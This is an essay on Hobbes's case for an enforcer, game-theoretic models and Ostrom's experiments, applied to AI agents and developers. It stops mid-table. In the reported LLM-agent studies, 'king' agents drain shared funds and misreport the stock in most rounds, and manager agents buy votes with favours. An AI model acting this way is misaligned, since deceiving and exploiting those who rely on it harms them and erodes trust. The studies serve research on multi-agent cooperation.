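# Third-party enforcement and Hobbes's Leviathan as ways to secure cooperation among AI agents and AI developers

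## Why would self-interested parties need an enforcer?

Third-party enforcement means that someone outside an agreement punishes or compels the parties, which makes it worthwhile for them to keep it, as courts do for contracts. In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes made the classic argument that cooperation depends on such enforcement. He argued that self-interested people cannot rely on each other's promises unless they live under a power that punishes whoever breaks them. This power is called the sovereign, or Leviathan, and later writers call the condition without it the state of nature.

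The argument has reappeared in work on artificial intelligence (AI). *Escaping the State of Nature* (Long, 2019), a Harvard undergraduate thesis, proposed a Hobbesian sovereign for groups of learning software agents. A similar question arises for the companies and governments that build AI, each of which might be more cautious if it could count on its rivals to do the same. Whoever designs the environment of software agents can build an enforcer into it, but nobody has that power over states. Both cases raise an older dispute about whether self-interested parties need an enforcer at all.

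### Hobbes's argument

Hobbes starts from the premise that people are roughly equal. They differ in strength and wit, but the weakest can still kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others who fear the same man. So nobody is strong enough alone to keep himself safe or the rest in order. Because their abilities are roughly equal, when two people want a thing they cannot both have, each thinks he has a fair chance of getting it.

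From here Hobbes derives three causes of quarrel: competition, diffidence and glory. Competition makes people attack for gain, and glory makes them fight over slights. Diffidence, an old word for distrust, matters most to his argument because it draws in people who have no wish to fight. Some people pursue conquest further than their safety requires. Someone who would gladly live within modest bounds cannot hold out against them for long by defence alone, so he has reason to strike first and gather power while he can. Hobbes calls the result war, meaning a known readiness to fight with no assurance to the contrary, and adds that sovereigns are in this state towards each other. As evidence, he points out that his readers lock their doors at night, and their chests even at home, although their country has laws and armed officers.

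In *Is Leviathan Required for a Peaceful Order?*, the economist Anthony de Jasay argues that Hobbes moves too quickly from shared desire to war. Two people who want the same thing may trade instead of fighting, and merchants carried goods between Venice and Egypt with little law to protect them. This is a fair objection to chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, but a weaker one to chapter 14, where the problem is that people may not keep their promises.

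Exchanges need more trust when one party has to perform before the other. Suppose one farmer helps with his neighbour's harvest in August and counts on help with his own in September. Once the first harvest is in, the neighbour already has what he wanted. Hobbes concludes that in the state of nature, whoever performs first "does but betray himself to his enemy". He considers what else might make the neighbour keep his word. Pride in keeping promises is too rare to count on, especially among people who pursue wealth or power over others. Fear of God, which an oath invokes, is commonly weaker than fear of other people. And fear of other people has little effect before there is a government, since when people are roughly equal in strength, nobody knows who would win until they fight. A common power strong enough to compel performance gives the neighbour a reason to help in September, and the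 first farmer, who knows this, a reason to help in August.

In chapter 15, Hobbes answers the "Foole", who thinks it reasonable to break a covenant whenever doing so benefits him. The reply covers cases where the other side has already performed, or where a power exists to compel performance. Hobbes argues that a gamble that can be expected to end in ruin is unreasonable even if it happens to succeed. He adds that nobody survives a state of war without allies. A man who shows that he thinks deceit reasonable can be accepted as an ally only through others' mistakes, which he cannot count on.

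This reply is in tension with the case for a sovereign because it rests on reputation. If a cheat risks losing his allies even in the state of nature, the farmer who goes first has some reason to trust the other after all. Pluma points out in *Will they automatically work together?* that cooperation was not uncommon in Hobbes's own state of war. The two positions are consistent if reason tells the second party to keep his word but the first party still cannot count on him to be reasonable. Hobbes does say that words cannot restrain passions such as ambition, avarice and anger. On that reading, the sovereign is needed to restrain people who act from passion or short-sightedness, and to reassure everyone who deals with them.

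In chapter 17, Hobbes argues that arrangements without a common ruler fail to protect people. A small band can be overwhelmed by a few extra men on the other side. A large crowd in which everyone follows his own judgement pulls in different directions, and an alliance formed for one war falls apart when the war ends. Bees and ants manage without a ruler, he says, because, unlike people, they do not compete for honour and their private good coincides with the common good. Since "covenants, without the sword, are but words," his remedy is for everyone to agree with everyone else to hand over their power to one man or one assembly, whose acts they will treat as their own. He states in chapter 15 that the punishment for breaking a covenant must be greater than the benefit people expect from breaking it.

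### The dilemma, the fine and the rival game

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can model that last condition. The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The table gives one player's payoffs.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | 0 |
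| **Defect** | 3 | 1 |

Defecting gets a player 1 more whatever the other player does. Two self-interested players who meet once therefore both defect and get 1 each, though they would have got 2 each by cooperating. A situation in which each party gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate is called a social dilemma. Talking beforehand does not help such players, because a promise doesn't change the payoffs in the table. They face a commitment problem, meaning they cannot make promises or threats that others have reason to believe. Michael Munger of Duke University, writing for Econlib, describes people in this position as "harmed by their inability to arrange to be coerced". Each player would give up something to be punishable, provided the other player became punishable too.

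Adding an enforcer who sees imperfectly changes these payoffs. It fines a defector an amount S with probability p, and mistakenly fines a cooperator the same amount with probability q. Against a cooperating partner, a cooperator expects 2 − qS and a defector expects 3 − pS. Cooperating is the better choice when (p − q)S is greater than 1, and the same condition holds against a defecting partner. If p = 0.5, q = 0.1 and S = 3, a player with a cooperating partner expects 2 − 0.3 = 1.7 from cooperating and 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 from defecting. Without the enforcer, both players would defect and get 1, so both gain from having it if running it reduces each player's payoff by less than 0.7.

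A small increase in the enforcer's errors can end cooperation. If it catches 40 percent of defectors instead of half, (p − q)S drops to 0.9 and everyone defects again. Wrongly fining 20 percent of cooperators would have the same effect. A heavier fine can restore the incentive to cooperate, but cooperators who are wrongly fined also lose more. S must exceed 1/(p − q) to deter defection, and it must stay below 1/q to leave cooperators better off than they were under mutual defection. Both conditions can hold only if p is more than twice q. An enforcer that fines half of all defectors and 30 percent of cooperators is therefore worse than none, whatever the size of the fine and even if it costs nothing to run.

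All this assumes that the state of nature is a prisoner's dilemma. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, whom Long follows, prefers to model it as a stag hunt, also known as the assurance game, after a story in Rousseau. Hunters can catch a deer only if all keep to their posts, but each can catch a hare alone. In Long's version, two hunters who cooperate get 4 each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, he gets 3 and the hunter left waiting for the deer gets 0. Nobody gains by defecting if his partner cooperates. With these payoffs, a hunter should go for the deer if he thinks the other is more likely than not to do so, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma he does better by defecting however confident he is that the other will cooperate.

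How much force an enforcer needs depends on the game. A fine below the threshold changes nothing in the prisoner's dilemma above, but even a small fine helps in the stag hunt. If a defector expects to lose 0.5, the confidence a hunter needs that the other will cooperate falls from one half to one quarter. Hobbes's text supports both readings. Under his law of nature, people should lay down their right to all things when others are willing to do so too, which is how a stag hunter reasons. Diffidence also fits the stag hunt, because it is a lack of assurance about what others will do. Competition and the Foole fit the prisoner's dilemma. A population that mixes the two types needs enough force to deter the Fooles, and perhaps little more, because the others will cooperate once they stop fearing the Fooles.

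### Cooperation without a sovereign

Repeated interaction can make an enforcer unnecessary. Suppose the same two players meet again after each round with probability w, and both follow a grim trigger strategy, cooperating until someone defects and defecting in every round after that. A player who always cooperates expects a total of 2/(1 − w). A player who defects now gets 3 in this round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 3 + w/(1 − w). Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when w is one half or more, and at exactly one half both totals are 4. If w is 0.9, the expected total is 20 for cooperating and 12 for defecting. The agreement is then self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps it out of self-interest.

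Repetition makes cooperation possible but not certain, because always defecting is also a best response to a player who always defects. With w at three quarters, two grim-trigger players expect 8 each. A constant defector gets 6 against a grim-trigger player and 4 against another defector, while a grim-trigger player gets 3 against a constant defector. Each player therefore does best by matching the other's strategy. This makes the repeated prisoner's dilemma an assurance game, in which the players lack grounds for expecting the better outcome. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom (2009) observes that results of this kind multiplied the possible outcomes, when economists had hoped for a sharper prediction. The argument for cooperation also requires that the players not know which round is the last. If both know, they have no reason to cooperate in that round, hence none in the round before,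 and so on back to the start.

People turn out to behave better than theories of pure self-interest predict. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested the assumption that people break promises under strong temptation unless an outside agent enforces them. Their subjects shared a common-pool resource, such as a fishery, that anyone can draw on and that overuse destroys. In the design described in Ostrom (2002), *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, eight people divided tokens in each round between a private investment with a fixed return and a common pool whose return per token fell as the group put more in. The group earned the most with 36 tokens in the pool. Theory predicted that each player would put in eight, for a total of 64, and that the group would get 39 percent of the attainable gain. Because the number of rounds was finite, theory also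 predicted that letting players talk or fine one another would make no difference.

These are the average results when each subject had 25 tokens a round. "After costs" subtracts both the fines and the fees that subjects paid to impose them.

| Condition | Share of maximum gain | After costs | Broken agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talk, no fines | 21% | – | – |
| One discussion | 55% | – | 25% |
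| Discussion before every round | 73% | – | 13% |
| Fines only | 37% | 9% | – |
| One discussion, then imposed fines | 85% | 67% | – |
| Discussion, then fines the group voted for | 93% | 90% | 4% |

Punishment without communication gave the worst results once its costs were subtracted. Subjects punished more than theory predicted, and mostly punished people who had overinvested. But *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom 1998) also describes "blind revenge", in which fined players retaliated against low investors they suspected of fining them. Communication without punishment did far better than Hobbes would have expected, partly because players scolded the anonymous cheats between rounds, and the cheats often started cooperating again. When another experimenter, Moir, told subjects which joint strategy was best, their behaviour changed for only one round, so information alone was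 not the cause. Ostrom's paper puts the baseline without communication slightly below zero, which makes the size of the gains uncertain, but not their ranking.

It is less clear how much fines add to discussion. Groups that held repeated discussions reached 73 percent, which was more than groups with a single discussion and imposed fines achieved after costs. Of the six groups that could choose their own fines, four did so and averaged 90 percent. The other two averaged 56 percent and broke their agreements 42 percent of the time. Groups able to agree on a penalty may have been more cooperative to begin with. In *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, Cason and Gangadharan (2016) later found that informal agreements worked, but that peer punishment raised neither cooperation nor yields, whether or not subjects could make such agreements.

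A defender of Hobbes could reply that the experimenters themselves acted as a sovereign of sorts, because they recorded every investment correctly and deducted every fine, and no subject could refuse to pay or walk off with another's earnings. Field studies answer this in part. Many farmers and fishers run their own irrigation systems and fishing grounds, and in a comparison of over 100 irrigation systems in Nepal that Ostrom cites, crude works of mud and sticks supported better yields than modern ones run by national agencies. But Ostrom concedes that in most modern economies, nearly every resource is subject to some rules made by outside authorities. These cases therefore show that users can do most of the enforcing themselves, but they are weaker evidence about what would happen with no state at all.

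Medieval trade looks like a cleaner test. A merchant at the Champagne fairs, the hub of European commerce in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, could promise goods of a certain quality, deliver worse, and never return. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) ask how judges who could not seize a distant merchant's property might still keep him honest. They first show that traders can stay honest even if no two of them meet twice, as long as a cheat's next partner knows what he did and cheats him in return. With the payoffs used above, their formula gives the same threshold as before, a one-half chance of further trade. But if nobody knows a stranger's history, everyone cheats at every opportunity.

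The judge in their model supplies the missing knowledge. Before a deal, each trader pays to ask whether the other has an unpaid judgment on record, and they trade if neither does. A trader who is then cheated can pay to complain, and the judge, who is assumed to be accurate and honest, awards damages. Nobody can force the cheat to pay, but an unpaid judgment stays on the record, and honest merchants will not deal with anyone who has one. Only traders who asked beforehand may complain afterwards, which gives each trader a selfish reason to do the checking that the whole community depends on.

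For the system to hold, the damages must cost the cheat at least what he gained and compensate the victim for the trouble of complaining. They must also be worth less to the cheat than his future trade, or he will leave without paying. In an example from Milgrom and colleagues with the same temptation to cheat as here, each query costs half the profit of honest trade, and the chance of further trade must then be at least two thirds. The remaining sanction is exclusion, which Hobbes also warned the Foole he would face.

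The historical accuracy of this account is disputed. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, conclude that public institutions enforced contracts at the fairs, and that the fairs rose and declined with the policies of the public authorities. Almendares (2025), in *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, mentions research that casts doubt on whether the merchants' law ever existed as a legal code. The model is still a proof that judges without force could be enough under stated conditions, but the best-known example of such judges may have had the backing of a state.

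### When the substitutes weaken

Reputation works least well among strangers. The judge records unpaid judgments by name, so a trader who can return under a new name escapes them. A merchant on his last voyage also has little to lose from being excluded.

Group size also matters. David Hume, whom Long quotes, thought that two neighbours could agree to drain a meadow but that a thousand could not, since each would try to leave the work to the rest. Grim triggers are also more fragile in large groups. If each member slips in 1 percent of rounds, a group of eight gets through a round without a slip 92 percent of the time, and a group of a hundred only 37 percent. Ostrom's subjects did not use grim triggers, which may be why their agreements survived occasional breaches, but they met face to face in groups of eight.

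Repetition, like a fine, deters defection less when actions are hidden. If a defection is detected with probability d and there are no false alarms, the chance of another round must be at least 1/(1 + d) to sustain cooperation. That threshold is one half when every defection is detected and about 91 percent when one in ten is. In the fining experiments, subjects saw every individual investment at no charge, but few fisheries have such monitoring.

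Cooperation is harder to sustain when parties can gain more by defecting. Groups that talked before every round reached 99 percent of the maximum when they had 10 tokens a round, but only 73 percent when they had 25. Ostrom compares the difference to cutting a forest with handsaws and with chain saws. In the repeated game, if the lone defector's payoff rises from 3 to 11, the chance of another round must be at least nine in ten for cooperation to last. If the payoff rises to 101, the chance must be at least 99 in 100.

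Some gains are so large that the winner no longer needs partners, so he loses nothing when they refuse to deal with him. The Foole's best example was a kingdom, which puts its winner beyond the reach of other people's anger. Hobbes replied that an attempt to seize one cannot reasonably be expected to succeed, and that success would teach others to try the same. The first reply depends on the odds, so it gives no reason for restraint to someone who has good grounds to think he will win.

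## Who would create the enforcer, and what would restrain it?

When reputation and repeated dealings are too weak to make parties keep their promises, Hobbes's remedy is an enforcer. One objection is that somebody has to set up the enforcer and pay for it, and people who cannot rely on each other's promises may be unable to rely on each other for that either. Another is that an enforcer with enough power to punish everyone can also use that power to rob them.

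### Paying for enforcement

Enforcement protects people whether or not they help pay for it, so each person can benefit while leaving the cost to others. Economists call this second-order free-riding. Suppose twenty players in the prisoner's dilemma above have the enforcer that raises each player's payoff from 1 to 1.7, and it costs 10 to run, or 0.5 each. If everyone pays, everyone ends up with 1.2, which is better than 1. But a player who doesn't pay while the other nineteen keep the enforcer running gets 1.7. If they all reason this way, there is no enforcer and they each get 1 again.

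The temptation to withhold payment disappears if a single missed payment would make the enforcer collapse. A player who withheld 0.5 would then lose 0.7, so he would pay as long as he expected the others to. This condition is sometimes realistic in a village but almost never in a country, where one person's refusal makes no difference.

This difficulty is especially acute for Hobbes's contract, because the agreement to obey a sovereign is itself a promise made in the state of nature. His text suggests two ways around it. First, once a sovereign exists, it can tax people and punish those who don't pay, so it needs voluntary support only at the start. Second, many states never had a voluntary start. In chapter 20 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes describes commonwealths that begin by conquest, in which the defeated submit to a victor who could otherwise kill them. He holds that promises made out of fear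 bind like any others, and that such a ruler has the same rights as one whom people chose. A conqueror is already armed, so nobody has to raise money for him. But this route makes the other objection worse, because it makes the enforcer whoever was best at taking things by force.

### Locke's lions

John Locke objected in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that an absolute ruler can be more dangerous than the people he is meant to protect his subjects from. He compared those who submit to such a ruler for protection from each other to people who avoid polecats and foxes but think it safe to be devoured by lions. He argued that someone exposed to the arbitrary power of one man who commands 100,000 is much worse off than someone exposed to the arbitrary power of 100,000 separate men. Locke concluded that rulers hold power on trust and that the people may take it back.

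Hobbes had already answered this kind of complaint. He argued that the worst any government does to its people in general is hardly noticeable beside the miseries of civil war. He also argued that a monarch has a reason to keep his subjects prosperous, because his riches and strength come from theirs. In chapter 29 he argued that a sovereign who is subject to the law needs a judge above him with the power to punish. That judge would be the real sovereign, and the same question would arise about him.

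The appeal to the monarch's interest works only for a ruler who expects to stay. A ruler who expects to be overthrown next month does better by taking everything now. The regress argument assumes that every enforcer needs another one above it, but a court, a parliament and an army may each depend on the others. Hobbes, who had just lived through the English Civil War, thought that dividing power this way leads to such wars.

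### Enforcement as a shared expectation

A different reply to Locke starts from the fact that no ruler enforces anything alone. An essay on democracy and AI from the Knight First Amendment Institute sets out this view, drawing on the economist Kaushik Basu. Nothing is enforced if police won't arrest, judges won't rule and presidents ignore court orders. Each of them acts partly on a guess about what the others will do, which is why Basu writes that "the state is nothing but a set of beliefs". Hobbes came close to this view in *Behemoth*, his history of the English Civil War, where he says that the power of the mighty rests on the opinion and belief of the people.

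Suppose each of a hundred officers would lose his post if he refused an order alone, but would go unpunished if more than half refused. Each should obey if he expects the others to obey, but can safely refuse if he expects most of them to refuse. Like the stag hunt, this game has two stable outcomes, obedience and refusal, and the same officers with the same weapons can end up in either.

In 2012, Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast built a model of legal order on similar foundations. In it, ordinary self-interested people punish wrongdoers, by means that range from criticizing them to refusing to deal with them. They need a central body to provide a single public classification of which acts deserve punishment, so that they all punish the same ones. The model requires this body to be stable, clear, general and neutral, because otherwise people will stop acting on what it announces. The Knight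 essay lists three possible reasons why anyone would take on the burden of punishing, but treats the question as open. People may have an innate taste for punishing wrongdoers, they may be punished themselves if they don't, or they may punish to signal that they still support the order and so keep it from collapsing.

This account weakens both objections but removes neither. An enforcer can grow out of habits of mutual punishment, with no founding contract, and it loses its power if enough people stop expecting others to obey. But the same mechanism also protects a tyrant, because every officer may privately want to refuse and still obey, thinking he would be the only one to refuse. This check on the enforcer also depends on its needing human cooperation, and a permanent software enforcer might not need it.

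### Choosing to be punishable

In the experiments of Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, people spent money to fine each other more often than theory predicted. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006), in *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions*, asked whether people would also choose to join a group with sanctions. In every round, their subjects chose between a group whose members could pay to punish or reward one another and a group without sanctions. Both groups played a public goods game, in which members contribute to a common fund that grows and is then split equally, so each member does best by contributing nothing while the others contribute.

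In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents the same choice human subjects had faced, between a group with sanctions and one without, and compared the results. Many of the human subjects preferred the group without sanctions at first, but 93 percent were in the group with sanctions by the end. They contributed 18.3 of their 20 tokens on average and punished more often than they rewarded.

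Each AI agent was a copy of a large language model, a system trained to predict text. It received the rules and the recent history, then stated its decisions. Seven agents played for 15 rounds. They could not talk, and their labels changed every round, so none could build a reputation. Spending one token on punishment took three tokens from the target, while spending one on a reward gave the recipient one.

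| Player | Share of choices for the group with sanctions | Average contribution (of 20) | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 93% (final rounds) | 18.3 | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 100% | 11.1 | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 28% | 5.4 | 0.60 |

Meta's Llama-3.3-70B looks more Hobbesian than the humans in every column but the last. Its agents joined the group with sanctions but gave about seventeen rewards for each punishment, and these rewards only moved tokens from one agent to another. Because the agents rarely defected, they had little to punish, so the result is weak evidence of whether they would pay for enforcement when it was needed. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons step by step before answering, mostly avoided the group with sanctions and contributed little. It wrote in one explanation that contributing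 nothing would maximise its own payoff where no mechanism enforced cooperation.

Both models date from late 2024 and are far behind current ones. The difference between them suggested that better reasoning makes agents worse at cooperating. Later work, including the 2026 benchmark CoopEval, reports a similar link. But the pattern was not uniform in the original results, where o3-mini at medium effort always chose sanctions.

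A group can also write its own rules. In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) had six agents play one of three games and vote every ten turns on amendments to a shared constitution. In 30 runs, no agent proposed that members pay to punish each other, although the public goods game already allowed it. A separate automated search for good rules did find a rule that agents should spend a token punishing anyone who fails to contribute. On a combined score for productivity, survival and lack of harm, groups in the public goods game averaged 0.47 under the rules from the search, 0.38 under rules they wrote themselves and 0.34 with no constitution.

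A typical rule in the self-governing groups was a 5 percent penalty for low contributions, but Niranjani and colleagues describe such rules as relying on voluntary compliance. The public goods game also discouraged punishment, because a built-in overseer eliminated the poorest player every ten rounds, and an agent that spent a token on punishing fell behind every player who left punishment to others. The rules from the search were not always better. When the researchers changed the game so that contributing destroyed value, agents under those rules kept contributing and punishing, and scored worst.

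Agents may reject enforcement even when they would not have to give anything up to carry it out. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) describes a simulated fishery in which five agents wrote laws as computer code. A law took effect automatically if a majority approved it, so no agent had to give anything up to enforce it. Laws that would exile a named member made up 17 percent of proposals, but only 1.6 percent of them passed. Many of these laws were meant to reduce the number of agents who needed food, not to punish an offence, so they are an imperfect test of willingness to punish, but they show that agents can think of severe measures and still reject them. Reasoning at length helped the group when the fishery was too small for all five. The agents proposed and passed more exile laws, and the share of runs that reached the end without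 starvation rose from 2.5 to 27.5 percent.

### A sovereign that grew out of robbery

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried to simulate Hobbes's whole account in *Artificial Leviathan*. Nine agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, each started with two units of food and ten of land, and ate one unit of food a day. Each day an agent could farm, trade, rob or donate. The victim of a robbery could fight back or concede. Conceding made the victim the robber's permanent subordinate. The robber could then take anything from the subordinate, but was expected to protect it from other agents.

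All four baseline runs ended with every agent under a single ruler. In the run the paper describes in detail, this happened on day 21. Across 85 runs, many with altered settings, robbery fell from 39 percent of actions before a ruler emerged to 4 percent afterwards, and farming rose from 48 to 74 percent.

This was commonwealth by conquest. The agents lost fights until giving in looked better than resisting; they never met and agreed to appoint a sovereign. No one had to fund the enforcer, so second-order free-riding never arose. The rules also strongly favoured a single ruler. Subordinates could not leave, and when their superior conceded to another agent, they came under that agent too. Each time one independent agent conceded to another, the number of independent agents fell by one, and nothing could raise it, so eight such concessions were enough to put all nine agents under one ruler.

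The researchers also supplied the motives. Their prompts described each agent as self-centred, suspicious of others, free of ethical restraint and wanting glory. Agents were instructed to rob if they ran short of food, and to concede only after losing many times to the same robber. Because the prompts assumed Hobbes's view of human psychology, the result cannot confirm that view. It does show that those assumptions, together with irreversible submission, can produce a sovereign.

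The ruler's restraint has a similar explanation. The prompt had told agents that robbing subordinates would bring them no fame. The ruler could have robbed defenceless subordinates daily, but the robbery rate was 4 percent, or about one robbery every three days if nine agents each act once a day. Given the prompt, this low rate does not necessarily answer Locke.

### Rulers who can take, and rulers who can punish

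In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) tested what happens when the strongest agent is free to take more. The simulation, SovSim, copies an experiment with human subjects by Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011), in which groups of four drew on a common fund once. In some groups, a "boss" moved last, after seeing what the others took, but had the same limit. In others, a "king" also moved last but could take everything that remained. Human kings took about $18 on average. When the money began as the players' private property, kings with the same power and equivalent payoffs took 63 cents.

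SovSim extends the game to twelve rounds. The stock starts at $120, and whatever remains after each round doubles, up to a maximum of $120. Each player earns a third of what he takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves. For each of six models, Borah ran every version five times and counted the runs in which the stock lasted all twelve rounds.

| Model | Equals | With a boss | With a king |
|---|---|---|---|
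| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| **Average fall from equals** | – | **53%** | **77%** |

With five more models included, the average drop was 35 percent under a boss and 73 percent under a king. Each cell had only five runs, but a drop from five successes to none is hard to attribute to chance.

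Hobbes claimed that a ruler's interest lies in his subjects' prosperity. It does in this game, but the results show that this interest does not guarantee restraint. If all four players take $15 a round, the stock recovers fully and each earns $20 a round, or $240 in total. A king who seizes the $75 that his subjects leave in the first round earns $25 and then nothing. GPT-4o's subjects almost never took more than a sustainable share, and its king waited until the final round to take a large amount. GPT-4o-mini's subjects were just as restrained, but its king took 96 percent of what they left and destroyed the stock almost at once. Yet in a separate test, most models, including GPT-4o-mini, had no trouble recognising that sustainable use pays more over several rounds.

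In another version, the king announced the size of the stock before the others chose. Kings misreported it in 108 of 115 rounds, and the average fall in survival grew to 87 percent. Any check based on shared expectations requires subjects to notice abuse, which is harder when they depend on the ruler for information.

But SovSim's king could only take. He could not fine a subject who took too much, and most of the models had kept the stock going without him. The study therefore tests the danger of unchecked power that Locke described, but not the enforcement that Hobbes thought made the danger worth accepting.

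In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) ran a public goods game for five agents in which a manager agent could spend its own tokens to fine or reward the others. The share of Grok 3 agents contributing anything rose from 16 percent without a manager to 100 percent with one. This rise can't be credited to a Hobbesian enforcer alone, because the groups with managers could also talk and the baseline groups could not. In a separate experiment without a manager, talk alone raised Grok's figure from 4.5 to 95 percent. For Qwen Plus, the most persistent defector, the share contributing was 62 percent with full communication and between 56 and 76 percent when a manager was added. As in Ostrom's experiments, communication seems to account for most of the increase in cooperation.

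Elections rarely removed a manager. Single-model groups never replaced one in 27 elections, and mixed groups did so in 4 of 48, partly because challengers split the opposing vote. Cooperation in the mixed groups was almost complete, so voters may have had little reason to replace the manager, and the low turnover does not prove that the elections failed. Paying the manager a salary had a clearer effect, as three models that had never offered private favours for votes began to do so. Seyedin and colleagues give no estimates of how much their results vary between runs, so small differences mean little.

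By contrast, *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) found that groups sharing a resource did better with elected leaders than with appointed leaders or none. As Rehm points out, those leaders could steer discussion but not bind anyone, so they had little power to abuse. In Rehm's own fishery, giving one agent the power to pass laws without a vote raised survival under severe scarcity only from 2.5 to 15 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

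### Agents with nothing at stake

In *Same Method, Different Task*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) object to this whole line of research. They argue that cooperation is a problem only for parties whose interests can conflict. A language model learned to predict text about such parties, and it suffers nothing when a simulated fisher starves. On this view, a model that cooperates may just be continuing a familiar story about cooperation.

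Their pilot study had 540 agents from three model families decide how much to withdraw from a shared store. Some agents only received a description of the payoffs, while others had a reserve that shrank each period and were removed if it ran out. Real consequences changed agents' reported strategies in two of the three families. But none of the 540 adopted a strategy of always taking the maximum, whereas about 30 percent of people free-ride in a comparable exercise. Between 22 and 32 percent of the agents with reserves went bankrupt, although taking more would have saved them.

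The pilot's acknowledged flaw is that the store always granted requests in full and never ran out for good. No agent's choice could affect another, so there was no commons dilemma and nothing to free-ride on. The bankruptcies are more informative, because those agents seem to have followed the story about a shared store and ignored the rules that decided their survival, though poor arithmetic could also explain the bankruptcies.

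*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) gives a separate reason for caution. In repeated public goods games, people contribute less over time, but agents running on Qwen 2.5, an older family of models, kept their contributions flat or raised them. Announcing the last round did not make them defect in it. Stronger models do respond to the end of a game, as GPT-4o's king did, so this failing may not be general.

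The objection mostly weakens claims about human politics. *Artificial Leviathan* is poor evidence that people would submit to a sovereign, because its agents had no fear of death beyond what the prompt described. The objection matters less for SovSim as a test of AI agents, because a program that drains a shared budget leaves it empty whether or not the program had anything at stake. When Borah replaced the titles with neutral labels for two models, the results barely changed, so the kings were not merely acting out the word "king."

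An AI agent's behaviour under one set of instructions is a weak guide to its behaviour under another. Rehm asked agents in a failing fishery to vote on a law that would remove them from the fishery. Ninety-one percent voted for their own removal when the prompt included a sentence about duty to the community, compared with 2.5 percent when the added sentence was about self-interest.

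## Can an institution make AI agents cooperate?

The agents in those experiments rarely set up an enforcer themselves, and their rulers often took whatever they could. But the designer of a marketplace or network for AI agents can write an institution into the software, so the agents do not have to agree on an enforcer first. An institution here means the rules, roles and expectations that shape what parties do and what happens as a result.

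### Ways to bind an agent

A commitment device is anything that compels a party to do what it promised. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes soft devices, which penalize breaking a promise, from hard devices, which remove the option of breaking it. A commander who burns the boats his army would need for a retreat is using a hard device. A party can make some commitments alone, while others need several parties' consent. Commitments can also be unconditional or depend on what others do.

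Only a conditional commitment solves the prisoner's dilemma. If one player commits to cooperating whatever happens, the other does best by defecting, for a payoff of 3. If the first player instead commits to cooperating if and only if the other does, the other gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Hobbes's covenant is conditional in this way, since each person gives up the right to govern himself on condition that the others do too.

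Institutions can supply such commitments with or without a central authority. In a decentralized institution, members keep order through their own reactions, such as refusing to deal with cheaters. In a centralized one, an authority sets the rules. One kind can turn into the other. For example, users of a file-sharing network may at first refuse to share with people who share nothing, and the network's software may later slow those people's downloads automatically.

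Dafoe and colleagues also warn that cooperation often depends on coercion and draws on the same skills, since an agent that can make credible promises can usually make credible threats. Cooperation can also harm outsiders, as when sellers keep an agreement to raise prices. Dafoe and colleagues still expect that broad improvements in the ability to cooperate will do more good than harm, partly because gains in coercive ability tend to cancel out when everyone has them. That argument is weaker if some agents gain far more coercive ability than others.

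### Mediators and contracts

A mediator is a third party that acts for players who choose to delegate their decision to it, following a plan announced in advance. In the prisoner's dilemma, a suitable plan is to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. The table shows one player's payoffs, using the same numbers as before.

| | Other delegates | Other defects | Other cooperates |
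|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| **Defect** | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **Cooperate** | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Delegating never leaves a player worse off, and it raises his payoff by 1 if the other player delegates too. The mediator fines nobody and only needs to know who has delegated. But delegation has to be final, because a player who could secretly take his move back would defect while the mediator cooperated for the other player, and get 3. Mutual defection also remains stable, because a player who delegates alone still gets 1.

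A contract changes the payoffs. Suppose both players sign an agreement that anyone who defects pays the other 2. Whatever the other player does, cooperating then yields 2 and defecting yields 1. This works like the earlier fine with perfect detection, except that the other player receives the money. If the enforcer collected the payment only 40 percent of the time, a defector would expect to lose 0.8, which is less than the 1 gained by defecting, and both players would defect again.

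### What the models did with them

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared these mechanisms with repetition and reputation. They told six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, to maximise their own points, and collected more than 50,000 decisions. Newer models have since surpassed all six.

The models played four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game with three players, the traveller's dilemma and the trust game. In the traveller's dilemma, each of two sellers gains by undercutting the other, until both charge the minimum. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, where 0 percent is the payoff if everyone defects and 100 percent is the payoff if everyone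 cooperates. The figures for single games are calculated from the study's average payoffs.

| Mechanism | All games | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Public goods |
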